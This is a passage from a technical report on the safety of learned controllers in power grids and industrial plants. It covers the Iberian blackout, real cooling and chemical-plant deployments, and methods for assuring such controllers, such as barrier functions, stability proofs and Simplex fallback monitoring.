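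This feedback loop differs from the oscillations in earlier examples because the correction had the wrong sign. A plant that disconnects because the voltage is too high raises it further. In the one-line equation for controllers, this corresponds to a negative k, which always makes the loop unstable. The error grows without overshooting, even if there is no delay. The second big loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third began about a second later.

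The safety margin was also very small. Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. At the rate the voltage rose at Olmedilla, a 5 kV margin would be used up in 19 seconds. The panel found that some plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

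### Automatic defences against a different failure

As generation disappeared, the frequency fell, which triggered the last line of defence described earlier, the automatic relays that disconnect customers. The relays worked as designed, and the frequency passed all six of their thresholds, from 49 to 48 Hz, in 1.4 seconds. But disconnecting customers removed equipment that absorbs reactive power and further reduced the flow through the lines, and both effects raised the voltage again. Bialek adds that blocking the relays would not have prevented the blackout either.

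The direct-current link to France kept exporting 1,000 MW, as its new setting required, from a grid that was running out of power. It was the last connection to fail. The lines that disconnected at 12:33:21 protected France, which lost only about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant.

The blackout is a serious problem for the argument that a runaway instability would have to get past several independent layers of defence. Those layers existed, but they were designed for a shortage of power, and one of them tended to make the voltage runaway worse.

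### Whether prices or schedules started it

Solar plants have a reason to switch off when the price turns negative, as happened on the Dutch grid. According to the Spanish government, day-ahead prices for the middle of the day on 28 April were zero or below, and prices in a later auction moved between positive and negative from one quarter-hour to the next.

The panel found that, under Spain's fixed-proportion rule, a fast change in a plant's target output produces a fast change in voltage. Some plants had no limit on how quickly their output could change, and the effect on voltage was sometimes comparable to switching a piece of grid equipment. Power Magazine lists schedule changes and market signals among the possible reasons for such drops in output. EPRI says that schedule changes on the hour have contributed to oscillations in the past.

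If the plants that reduced output by 500 MW after 12:32 absorbed reactive power in the same proportion to their output as those near Granada, the reduction would have removed about 230 megavars of absorption, more than the Granada disconnection did.

None of this establishes that a price caused that reduction. An early presentation, EPRI (2025), showed a sudden frequency change at 12:30 and listed a market effect, an ordered reduction in output or a disconnection as possible explanations. The evidence suggests that market schedules can move the voltage and that Spain's rules for renewable plants amplified this effect, but it doesn't support describing the blackout as a price-driven crash.

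### How much time the operators had

Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the final voltage rise and the Granada disconnection. About 21 seconds after the disconnection, the voltage at one substation reached 443.8 kV. Power plants are not required to withstand a voltage that high, so further disconnections were to be expected.

At 12:32, Spain was using about 58 per cent of its reactor capacity, so more was available. A few minutes earlier, staff had connected five reactors at roughly two a minute. At that pace, if they had recognised the danger at 12:32:00, they could have connected two or three more before 12:33:18. According to Bialek, about half of France's reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

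Other remedies were much slower. During the second oscillation, Red Eléctrica had asked for another gas-fired power station in the south. The fastest one available needed 90 minutes to start, even though it was still warm from running that morning. Software might not have helped either. EPRI notes that tools for assessing a grid's security typically run every five or ten minutes unless something triggers them. Without a trigger, a tool on a five-minute schedule would have had just over a one-in-four chance of running during the 84 seconds.

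The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning machinery would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronised with the rest of Europe's, according to passages of the final report quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

Spain lacked faster automatic control of voltage, so excluding automation would not have made the grid safer. But a person supervising an AI controller could not have served as its fallback in a failure this fast, because there would have been little left to control by the time they understood what was happening.

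### The outage and its cost

Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Engineers restarted some power stations without outside supply and brought in power from France and Morocco. Attempts to rebuild the grid locally failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia. Some emergency units did not start, voice communications failed at generating and distribution companies, and solar plants that nobody could control disturbed the small networks that engineers were trying to stabilise. Red Eléctrica (2026) counts more than 7,000 remote switching operations.

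At least seven people in Spain and one in Portugal may have died because of the outage, from causes such as candle fires and generator fumes. Metro networks stopped, according to *Obsolete electricity grid triggered blackout in Portugal and Spain, experts reveal* (Pacheco, 2025). The blackout also stranded people on trains and disrupted traffic signals and telecommunications.

The market value of the missing electricity was far smaller than the economic loss. If all the demand had gone unmet for ten hours, the shortfall would have been about 315,000 megawatt-hours, worth less than €6 million at Spain's average wholesale price that day of €18.50 per megawatt-hour. Most of the loss came from the work, travel and communication that tens of millions of people had to do without. A controller trained to minimise the cost of electricity at market prices would therefore have almost no incentive to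 avoid a blackout.

### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed the generating companies. It said that some plants had disconnected when they should not have, that others had broken voltage control rules, and that it had planned the day assuming that everyone would comply. It added that its own reactors and capacitors had worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that power stations were supposed to provide.

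EPRI's review, which the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, puts more weight on how Red Eléctrica ran the grid. Like Red Eléctrica's own account, it is strongest on the other side's failings. It describes persistent overvoltage problems and more than a hundred manual switching operations that morning, enough to make it hard for operators to track the grid's condition.

The panel's findings support parts of both accounts. Several large conventional generators provided the required reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time, and faced no financial penalty for it. But the generators were not responsible for the hand-operated reactors or the wide voltage range, so Red Eléctrica's 2026 claim that the official reports confirmed its conclusions is only partly right. Renewable energy associations, quoted by Strategic Energy, point out that the law at the time did not allow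 their plants to control voltage.

ENTSO-E's panel assigned no liability. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator, CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches and against the big generating companies for "serious" ones. The proceedings were still undecided when Bialek wrote in August. The political argument is over renewable energy and Spain's plan to close its nuclear plants. It seems fair to conclude, as Bialek does, that renewables did not cause the blackout by themselves, but that Spain added them faster than it adapted the way it controlled the grid.

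The final report made 22 voluntary recommendations. Spain had already acted on one of the most important by changing its rules in June 2025 so that renewable plants could help control voltage. Red Eléctrica began authorising them to do so in October, and further rules followed in 2026. Bialek mentions no comparable progress on automatic reactors or on narrowing the voltage range to the 380 to 420 kV used elsewhere in Europe.

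### Different settings, one failure

None of the investigations attributes the blackout to AI. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. The devices at the centre of the final cascade followed fixed ratios and preset thresholds, but pv magazine reports that the investigating panel could not explain some of the disconnections because data were missing. Investigators would need much better records to work out why a learned controller acted as it did.

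The German solar inverters described earlier were dangerous because they all had the same threshold. Spanish plants had different settings but still failed one after another, because each disconnection pushed the voltage closer to the next plant's limit. The different settings only spread the failures over about 20 seconds. Using different AI models at different plants would therefore not be enough to prevent a cascade if each model protected its plant by disconnecting it.

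Under the new Spanish rules, plants should counteract voltage rises instead of reinforcing them, because they will absorb more reactive power as the voltage increases. Stability then depends on the gain and delay of their responses. Neighbouring plants measure nearly the same voltage, so their responses add up, like those of the seven controllers in the example grid. Bialek warns that engineers understand individual inverters well but not the behaviour of thousands connected together. Portugal's experience is somewhat reassuring, because renewable plants above 1 MW already help control voltage there, and the country had no voltage problem until the collapse in Spain brought down its grid too.

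## Learned controllers that have run real plants

Learned controllers have run cooling plants and part of a chemical works, and the published accounts report energy savings and no accidents. These cases are the best evidence that AI can be an ordinary component of infrastructure. None of the failures described so far involved a learned controller running physical equipment.

How much these deployments show about the risk depends on how much authority the AI had. An AI can recommend settings for staff to enter, send target values to the existing controllers, or operate a valve directly. Staff can reject a bad recommendation before it affects the plant, but a wrong valve position takes effect at once.

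### Google's data centres

Google first used AI to recommend how to run its data-centre cooling. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from the records of thousands of sensors to predict the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to its computers' energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. In a live test, cooling used 40 per cent less energy, which cut the building's total energy overhead by 15 per cent.

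Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether they could have the savings without the work. By 2018 Google was letting the system change the settings itself at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The networks predict the effect of many possible actions and discard those they are unsure about.
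2. The software checks the best remaining action against limits that the operators wrote.
3. The data centre's own control system checks the command again, against its own limits, before carrying it out.
4. If the plant breaks a limit anyway, the AI loses control automatically, and the handover is gradual to avoid a sudden change.

Staff can also switch off AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary handwritten rules. The local check is especially valuable because it runs in the building, so a fault in the cloud, where the AI runs, does not disable it. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the plant could handle and accepted smaller savings as a result.

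The reported saving rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to the growing amount of training data. But they compared the AI with the data centres' past performance, so the reported saving would also include any gains from repairs or equipment upgrades made since then.

### Alternate days in two buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane made a fairer comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their learned controller ran the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site it alternated daily with Trane's handwritten controller for three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather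 and demand for cooling.

The AI used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's controller at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the saving over a typical building might be larger. The saving shrank on hot days with heavy demand, when the equipment was close to full capacity and the AI had few choices.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this as a real case of reinforcement learning but questions whether Google's data centres are one, because a system can predict and then optimise without learning by trial and error. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to Google's. Whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning matters little for stability, since both controllers got their rules from data.

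Every five minutes, the controller evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each combination, and the controller used the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. It added this uncertainty to a prediction before comparing the total with a limit. If the limit was 45°F, for example, a prediction of 44.7°F would pass with an uncertainty of 0.2 degrees but fail with 0.5.

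An early version of the networks exposed a weakness in this safeguard. They had learned from records of the handwritten controller, which did much the same thing every day. The networks could predict energy use well from the weather and demand alone, so many of them did not use the settings at all. Ten networks that don't use a setting will presumably make the same wrong prediction about the effect of changing it.

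The problem did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers from two to one, and checking whether predicted energy use changed as an engineer would expect. To fix it, they gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from days when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the handwritten controller.

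The 59 limits on commands and 24 limits on the resulting measurements also caused trouble. The controller could guarantee that its commands would stay within their limits, but it could only predict whether the measurements would. Building managers had never had to write such rules down precisely, and some combinations left no permitted command, so the plant went back to the handwritten controller. At other times the AI was forbidden to do things that the handwritten controller did routinely, and the engineers relaxed the rules.

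Sensors drifted, stuck or jumped. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the shared pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced 45°F in the pipe. Comparing sensors like this might have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, but it also made the controller depend on the error. If a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the 47°F setting would produce water 2°F over the limit until the controller adapted.

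The networks were retrained every day on data that their own decisions had produced, and this loop seems to have helped. Savings grew during the trial, although Luo and colleagues say that software fixes and cooler autumn weather may also explain this. A chiller responds to a command in nearly the same way whatever the controller has learned, so each day's data improved the networks' model of the same machine. A market lacks this advantage because rival traders change their behaviour in response to the controller.

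### Two valves at a chemical plant

The AI with the most direct control runs part of a butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Butadiene is an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and a distillation column separates it from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves have to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic controllers could not cope with sudden changes in the weather, so operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

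The control-systems maker Yokogawa (2022) reports that a reinforcement-learning controller ran the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022 while people only monitored it. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it a year later. By then, according to Yokogawa (2023), the controller had kept working while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and had used 40 per cent less steam than the operators to maintain the liquid level. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that it was still running in 2026, after more than four years.

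The project took 18 months to reach the 35-day test. The controller learned on a simulator, and engineers checked its decisions against past and live data. If they could not explain its behaviour, they retrained it. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the accepted ones by hand. The AI controlled the valves directly only after this stage, and within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

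Operators could stop the AI at any time, but during the test several of them phoned a colleague first to ask whether they should. According to Yokogawa's *“A world's first” is now routine*, they were nervous because the AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The right to intervene is less useful if operators doubt their own judgement when they need to use it, although those in Yokkaichi had time to ask for advice.

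Training on a simulator avoids dangerous experiments on a real plant, but the simulator has to be right about conditions that operators normally avoid. Guo and Barooah (2025), in *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers*, tested a widely used chiller model by cutting the flow of cooling water to a tenth of normal. The model predicted that the water would leave at 90°C, because it had no upper limit on how much heat the chiller could remove. A real chiller would stop removing enough heat long before that, and water above about 49°C can damage the pipes. A controller trained on this model might learn to save energy by nearly stopping the pumps, since the simulated building would still stay cool. Guo and Barooah published a corrected model, but simulators may still contain errors that engineers haven't found.

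### How far to trust these results

| System | What the AI did | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Recommended settings | The same site without recommendations | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google, 2018 | Changed settings | Past performance | 12%, later about 30% |
| University campus | Changed settings | Handwritten controller on alternate days | 9% |
| Mixed-use building | Changed settings | Handwritten controller on alternate days | 13% |
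| Chemical plant | Moved two valves | Operators working by hand | 40% of steam used to hold the level |

Savings were smallest in the most careful comparison. That may be a coincidence, since the plants differ, but it is a reason not to expect savings of 30 or 40 per cent elsewhere.

All of these reports come from organisations that built, sold or bought the system. A company whose AI damaged a chiller or spoiled a batch of butadiene would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of published accidents is weak evidence of how many trials went badly. Luo and colleagues give the most informative account because they describe what went wrong, but they do not say how often the AI lost control of the plant.

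Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the AI model was replaced after a maintenance shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown, and cited this as evidence of robustness. In the later account, it said a new, more stable version started up after the shutdown in early 2022. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the model's ability to cope with a changed plant, which matters for safety, is less certain than the announcement suggests.

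A perfect record at one plant cannot rule out rare failures. A controller that caused trouble once every 16 months on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of running for four years without any. Four years is about 35,000 hours, while the Indonesian investigators' limit for a "hazardous" aircraft fault was one in 10 million hours. The record is good evidence that learned control can work day to day, but almost no evidence about accidents that rare.

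### What AI does on power grids now

Most of the AI that grid operators and utilities have publicly described is used for forecasting, planning or advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the system operator for most of Texas, covers uses in planning and operations and presents AI as an aid to real-time decisions. CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, finished a guide to AI for control rooms in 2024 after more than two years of work. One concern in the guide is that operators have too much data to absorb.

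Much of the newest work is even further from live control. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are applying machine learning to plans for connecting new equipment to the grid. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* describes similar work at the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy. Engineers normally have months to find a mistake in a connection study.

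No grid operator appears to have reported publicly that a learned controller commands its transmission network without human approval. This is weak evidence that none does, because operators do not publish everything their control rooms run. An AI that only makes forecasts can also affect the grid without human approval. If dispatch software uses its forecasts to send orders to power stations automatically, a bad forecast changes the flow of power before anyone reviews it. Battery owners can also let trading software move power without the control room's approval.

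Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a New York audit of utilities' AI use that identified "growing dependency" on AI as a risk. In Larson (2026), *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*, Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues that AI in power stations depends on trusted control and cybersecurity. Siemens Energy sells control systems and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the experience at Google and in Yokkaichi supports it.

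Human approval works only where there is time for it. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, published a voluntary guideline on very large new consumers of electricity, such as data centres. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC reliability guideline signals expanded focus on reliability effects* (2026), NERC had seen such customers cut their demand, or make it oscillate, within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. Fixed automatic rules handle most events that fast today. If utilities want AI to handle them, it will have to act without approval, and the experience from cooling plants will help little.

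### Why it worked, and what a grid lacks

The processes were slow. The cooling controllers acted every five minutes, and the column in Yokkaichi could go about 15 minutes between adjustments. In the cooling plants, faster conventional controllers continued to hold each pump and chiller to the AI's latest target. The Iberian grid, by contrast, collapsed in 84 seconds, less than a third of the cooling controllers' five-minute interval.

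The cooling systems also had room for error. Water that is 2 degrees too warm makes a building slightly less comfortable, and Google gave up some savings to keep its AI well away from the plant's limits. In Spain, by contrast, the voltage margin was 5 kV at most. Grids have wide margins at quiet times, but operators need the most help when margins are narrow. In Luo and colleagues' trial, the AI helped least when the equipment was close to its limits.

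Each plant had a single controller in charge, so the trials could alternate between the AI and the handwritten rules and measure the difference. Neither the weather nor any rival controller reacted to the change. On a grid, a battery fleet that alternated daily between its old controller and a new one would change the prices and imbalances that all the other fleets respond to. Those fleets would adapt, and the trial would no longer test the two controllers under the same conditions.

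Finally, each plant could go back to the handwritten rules or experienced operators that had run it before. Engineers call an automatic backup of this kind a fallback controller. It is simpler than the main controller and takes over when the main one leaves its operating envelope, the range in which it is allowed to act. Grids have reserves and protective relays, but these can act too slowly to stop a fast swing or, as in Spain, make it worse.

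Widely used cooling software could also make many buildings change their power use at once. If a faulty update simultaneously switched off 1 MW of chillers in each of 1,000 buildings, the buildings would only start to warm up, but the grid would suddenly have a surplus of 1,000 MW.

Some grid work resembles running a cooling plant. Spain's system operator decides a day ahead which power stations will control the voltage, and engineers have hours to check that choice and a known method to fall back on. The successes with learned control are a fair argument for trying it on this kind of work, but they provide very little evidence for letting a learned controller decide, within a second of a voltage rise, whether to disconnect a solar plant.

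## What engineers would have to show before deployment

Before a learned controller could take on faster or riskier work than cooling a building, engineers would have to make a safety case for it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It would have to cover the data the controller reads, the controller itself, the protection around it, the other controllers on the same grid, and every later change. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends making each claim explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Engineers who call a controller safe would therefore have to state which failures they mean and how often those may happen.

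### Why a long test is not enough

The obvious evidence is a long run without accidents. If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test long enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

If λ is one failure in 10 million hours, the limit that the Indonesian investigators used for a "hazardous" aircraft fault, the test requires about 30 million failure-free hours, or some 3,400 years for one unit. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47 million hours.

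Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who has watched a program run for some period without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will run for the same period again without failing. By the same reasoning, the controller at the Yokkaichi chemical plant, which has run for about 35,000 hours, has about one chance in 290 of running another 10 million hours without failing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how much testing a stricter aviation target would require, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testing one unit would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 units at the same time would still take 114 years.

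Butler and Finelli found an exception for programs that make few decisions an hour, because a test computer can run through many years of their decisions quickly. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes 360 million decisions in 30 million hours. If each decision takes a tenth of a second to compute, one computer could run them all in about 14 months. A controller that acts every four seconds would need 86 years on one computer, or less than a year on a hundred.

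However, this test runs in a simulator, so its result is only as reliable as the simulator. With the chiller model that predicted water at 90°C, a controller that nearly stopped the pumps would have passed, however many million hours the simulation ran. The simulated faults and weather would also have to occur about as often as in reality, and nobody has good data on events that happen once in a thousand years.

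### How independent protection lowers the requirement

Engineers can accept a less reliable learned component if a separate safeguard can stop its mistakes from causing accidents. The accident rate is then the rate of dangerous commands multiplied by the chance that the safeguard fails when needed.

| | Learned controller alone | With independent protection |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted rate of dangerous commands | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |
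| Failure-free hours needed | 30 million | 30,000 |
| Time for one unit | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Permitted failures of the protection | None in place | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| Successful trials of the protection needed | None | About 3,000 in a row |

Both columns lead to the same accident rate, but a company could feasibly produce the evidence in the second. The four years at Yokkaichi would be just long enough if the controller issued no dangerous command in that time and neither it nor the plant changed. A trial of the protection might take minutes, so running 3,000 of them is manageable.

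The multiplication is valid only if the two parts fail independently. Suppose that 1 per cent of the faults behind dangerous commands also disable the protection, perhaps because both read the same broken sensor. The accident rate would rise to eleven times the target, and making the protection more reliable would barely reduce it.

Protection written separately from the controller won't necessarily fail independently of it. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A second neural network trained on the same records would probably have the same trouble with rare events. A simple rule that uses different sensors is a better candidate for independent protection.

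### Readings that are wrong, late or missing

Engineers would first have to show that the controller acts on accurate readings or detects when it has none. A range check, which rejects physically impossible values, would have caught the absurd reading on the Ethiopian aircraft. It probably would not have caught the steady error on the Indonesian one, because that required comparing the reading with a second source.

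A third sensor makes it possible to settle a disagreement between two by majority. The usual method is to take the middle value, so that one bad sensor can't move the result outside the range of the two good readings. If each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at a given moment, and they fail independently, two or more are wrong about 3 times in a million. But if 1 per cent of the faults affect all three, for instance because one workshop calibrated them all wrongly, those shared faults alone add 10 in a million. Butler and Finelli point out that such calculations depend on assuming that the failures are independent.

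*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous systems, recommends using different kinds of sensor or algorithm rather than identical copies, because different kinds share fewer faults. On a grid, a battery's controller could check a reported surplus against the frequency at the battery's own terminals, which comes from a different instrument and does not pass through the market's computers.

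A controller can also receive conflicting signals from prices and physical measurements when both are correct. The Netherlands may have surplus power while Europe as a whole is short. The Dutch price is then a reason for a battery to charge, while the low frequency is a reason for it to discharge. A sensible rule is for the controller to use the price to choose commands only within limits set by physical measurements, and to ignore the price when the frequency is close to its own limit.

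The safety case also has to cover missing data. At Citigroup, the software replaced a missing price with −1, and the result looked like the number the trader expected. A controller should treat an outdated price as missing, and handle any missing price without substituting a number. It should hold its output and then return slowly to its declared schedule, because a sudden drop to zero output would unbalance the grid. The engineers would have to demonstrate this for a feed that stops, one that freezes on an old value, and one that arrives late with a correct-looking timestamp.

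### How a barrier function restricts commands

Engineers would next have to show that the controller is stable by a comfortable margin. Stability margins measure how much could change before the controller became unstable. In the earlier example grid, a single controller with a gain of 0.15 and one step of delay could have its gain raised more than sixfold before its swings grew. With the same gain, its delay could instead rise from one step to nine. With six such controllers together, the gain could rise by only 11 per cent. For a neural network, engineers would have to base the margin on its strongest response anywhere in its operating envelope.

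A stable controller can still pass through a dangerous state on the way to a safe one. A control barrier function prevents this by limiting how fast the plant may approach the edge. It is a score, B, that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its boundary. In the form that Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use, every state in the region must have at least one available command for which

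dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

Here dB/dt is how fast the score is changing, and α is any function that is zero at zero and rises with B. The condition allows B to fall quickly far from the edge but not at all at the edge, so the plant never crosses it.

In the 2,000 MW grid from the discussion of trading pauses, a shortage of 200 MW makes the frequency fall by about 0.5 Hz a second. Relays start to disconnect customers at 49 Hz. Let B be the frequency minus 49 Hz, and let α(B) be 0.5·B.

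| Frequency | Fastest permitted fall | Largest permitted shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 Hz | 0.50 Hz a second | 200 MW |
| 49.5 Hz | 0.25 Hz a second | 100 MW |
| 49.2 Hz | 0.10 Hz a second | 40 MW |
| 49.0 Hz | None | None |

Suppose a learned controller commands a battery fleet to charge at 150 MW while the grid is otherwise in balance. At 50 Hz the filter lets the command through. At 49.5 Hz it cuts the charging to 100 MW, and at 49.2 Hz to 40 MW. If the grid is already 60 MW short at 49.2 Hz, the filter makes the fleet supply 20 MW instead. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, showed how to build such conditions into an optimisation that runs in real time. Such a filter picks the permitted command closest to the controller's, so it leaves commands that are already permitted unchanged.

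The filter depends on frequent readings. With these numbers, it works if it updates at least every two seconds. If it updated every four seconds, it could allow a 200 MW shortage at 50 Hz and not take another reading until the frequency had fallen to 48 Hz. The filter also depends on having enough power available. If a power station failure left the grid 400 MW short and the fleet could supply only 100 MW, no available command would satisfy the inequality.

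*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) presents such a filter for whole grids. It wraps around existing controllers and covers voltage as well as frequency. The researchers report certifying it for forecast errors within a set bound on two standard test grids, the larger with 39 connection points. Their analysis applies only between switching events and excludes equipment that hits a hard limit. Plants that switched off at a voltage threshold drove the Spanish blackout, so such a certificate would have stopped applying when the first large group disconnected.

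### What researchers have proved about neural controllers

To prove that a controller is stable, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function, another score V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls as the plant moves. In the one-line model without delay, V = x² works. Each step multiplies V by (1 − k)², which is below 1 exactly when k is between 0 and 2, the limit given earlier.

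Nobody can guess V so easily for a neural network, so researchers train a second network to find it. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, do this in a cycle:

1. A network learns a candidate V from sampled states of the plant.
2. Its neurons switch on and off at sharp boundaries. These divide the possible states into regions, and V has a constant slope within each.
3. The software checks that V is positive at every region's corners and falls throughout the region.
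4. Any state that fails the check goes back into the training data, and the cycle repeats until none is left.

The third step makes this a proof rather than a test, because it covers all the states in a region at once. The researchers' hardest example with a neural controller was a robot arm with two joints, which has four state variables, the angle and speed of each joint. The proof took 53 minutes, just within their one-hour limit.

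| Result | System | States | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | Any difference between the arm and its equations |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Spread of an epidemic, no neural controller | 10 | Any difference between the epidemic and its equations |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone with a neural controller | 10 | Limits on commands, and whether the drone stays in the region |
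| Kamal and colleagues | Wind turbine and diesel generator | 4 | The full microgrid, which they only simulated |

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains and certifies the drone's controller together in under 11 minutes. It proves that the drone's path draws steadily closer to the planned one while the drone stays well inside a set region. In simulations, some paths left the region and came back, but the proof doesn't cover those. The method checks 1,024 combinations for a system with ten states, and the number doubles with each added state, so a grid of ten generators with four states each would need about a trillion.

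The most closely related result is from Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*. An optimisation program worked out good responses to many simulated disturbances, and a neural network learned to imitate them. To impose a stability condition during training, the researchers bounded each neuron's response between two straight lines and required V to fall for any response within those bounds. The condition applies to a simplified linear model with four states. In a detailed simulation of a 33-point microgrid, with several turbines acting separately, the controller kept the frequency close to the set limits, but no proof covers that case.

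Engineers can now prove more than they could a few years ago, and may already be able to produce such proofs for a battery or a single turbine. They cannot yet do so for a national grid, which has thousands of interacting machines. Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking this type of certificate is "co-NP-complete", which means that no known method is fast in every case.

A more basic objection is that the model of the plant is always wrong. Littlewood and Strigini raised this objection to software proofs in general, which apply to a description of the product and its surroundings, not to the real product. Sometimes the gap is deliberate. The stability problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a neural network trained to approximate a drone, so a correct proof is about the approximation. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing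 Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) works from known equations but leaves out a small area around the target, where V falls too slowly for the software to check. Its proof can therefore show that a pendulum ends up near the upright position, but not that it settles there.

The best way to deal with an inaccurate model is to prove stability for every plant within a stated distance of it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended barrier functions to plants that depart somewhat from their equations. Engineers could then measure the gap between model and plant during operation. If the model predicts a fall of 0.1 Hz and the frequency falls by 0.3 Hz, the proof no longer applies, and the controller should lose its authority before anything goes wrong.

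### Handing over while recovery is still possible

An exchange can halt trading, but a grid needs another controller to take over. The standard arrangement is called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on dangerous equipment. The safe controller, or fallback, can be slow and wasteful because it only has to keep the plant out of danger.

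The monitor has to switch to the fallback before a limit is broken. Suppose the learned controller has left the example grid 100 MW short, so the frequency is falling by 0.25 Hz a second, and the fallback takes two seconds to have any effect. The frequency will drop another 0.5 Hz in that time, so the monitor has to switch at 49.5 Hz or higher to keep it above 49 Hz. A monitor set to 49.2 Hz would detect the danger but still let the frequency fall to 48.7 Hz. If the shortage were 200 MW, the monitor would have to switch at 50 Hz, before the frequency had begun to fall.

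Engineers have to work out the fallback's recoverable region, the states from which it can still return the plant to safe operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that calculate, within the time available, every state the plant could reach next, and switch to the fallback if any of them is unsafe.

Ethiopian Airlines 302 shows what happens outside that region. The crew stopped MCAS by switching off the stabiliser's motor, but too late to regain control of the aircraft. Switching it off while the stabiliser was close to its balanced position would probably have saved the flight.

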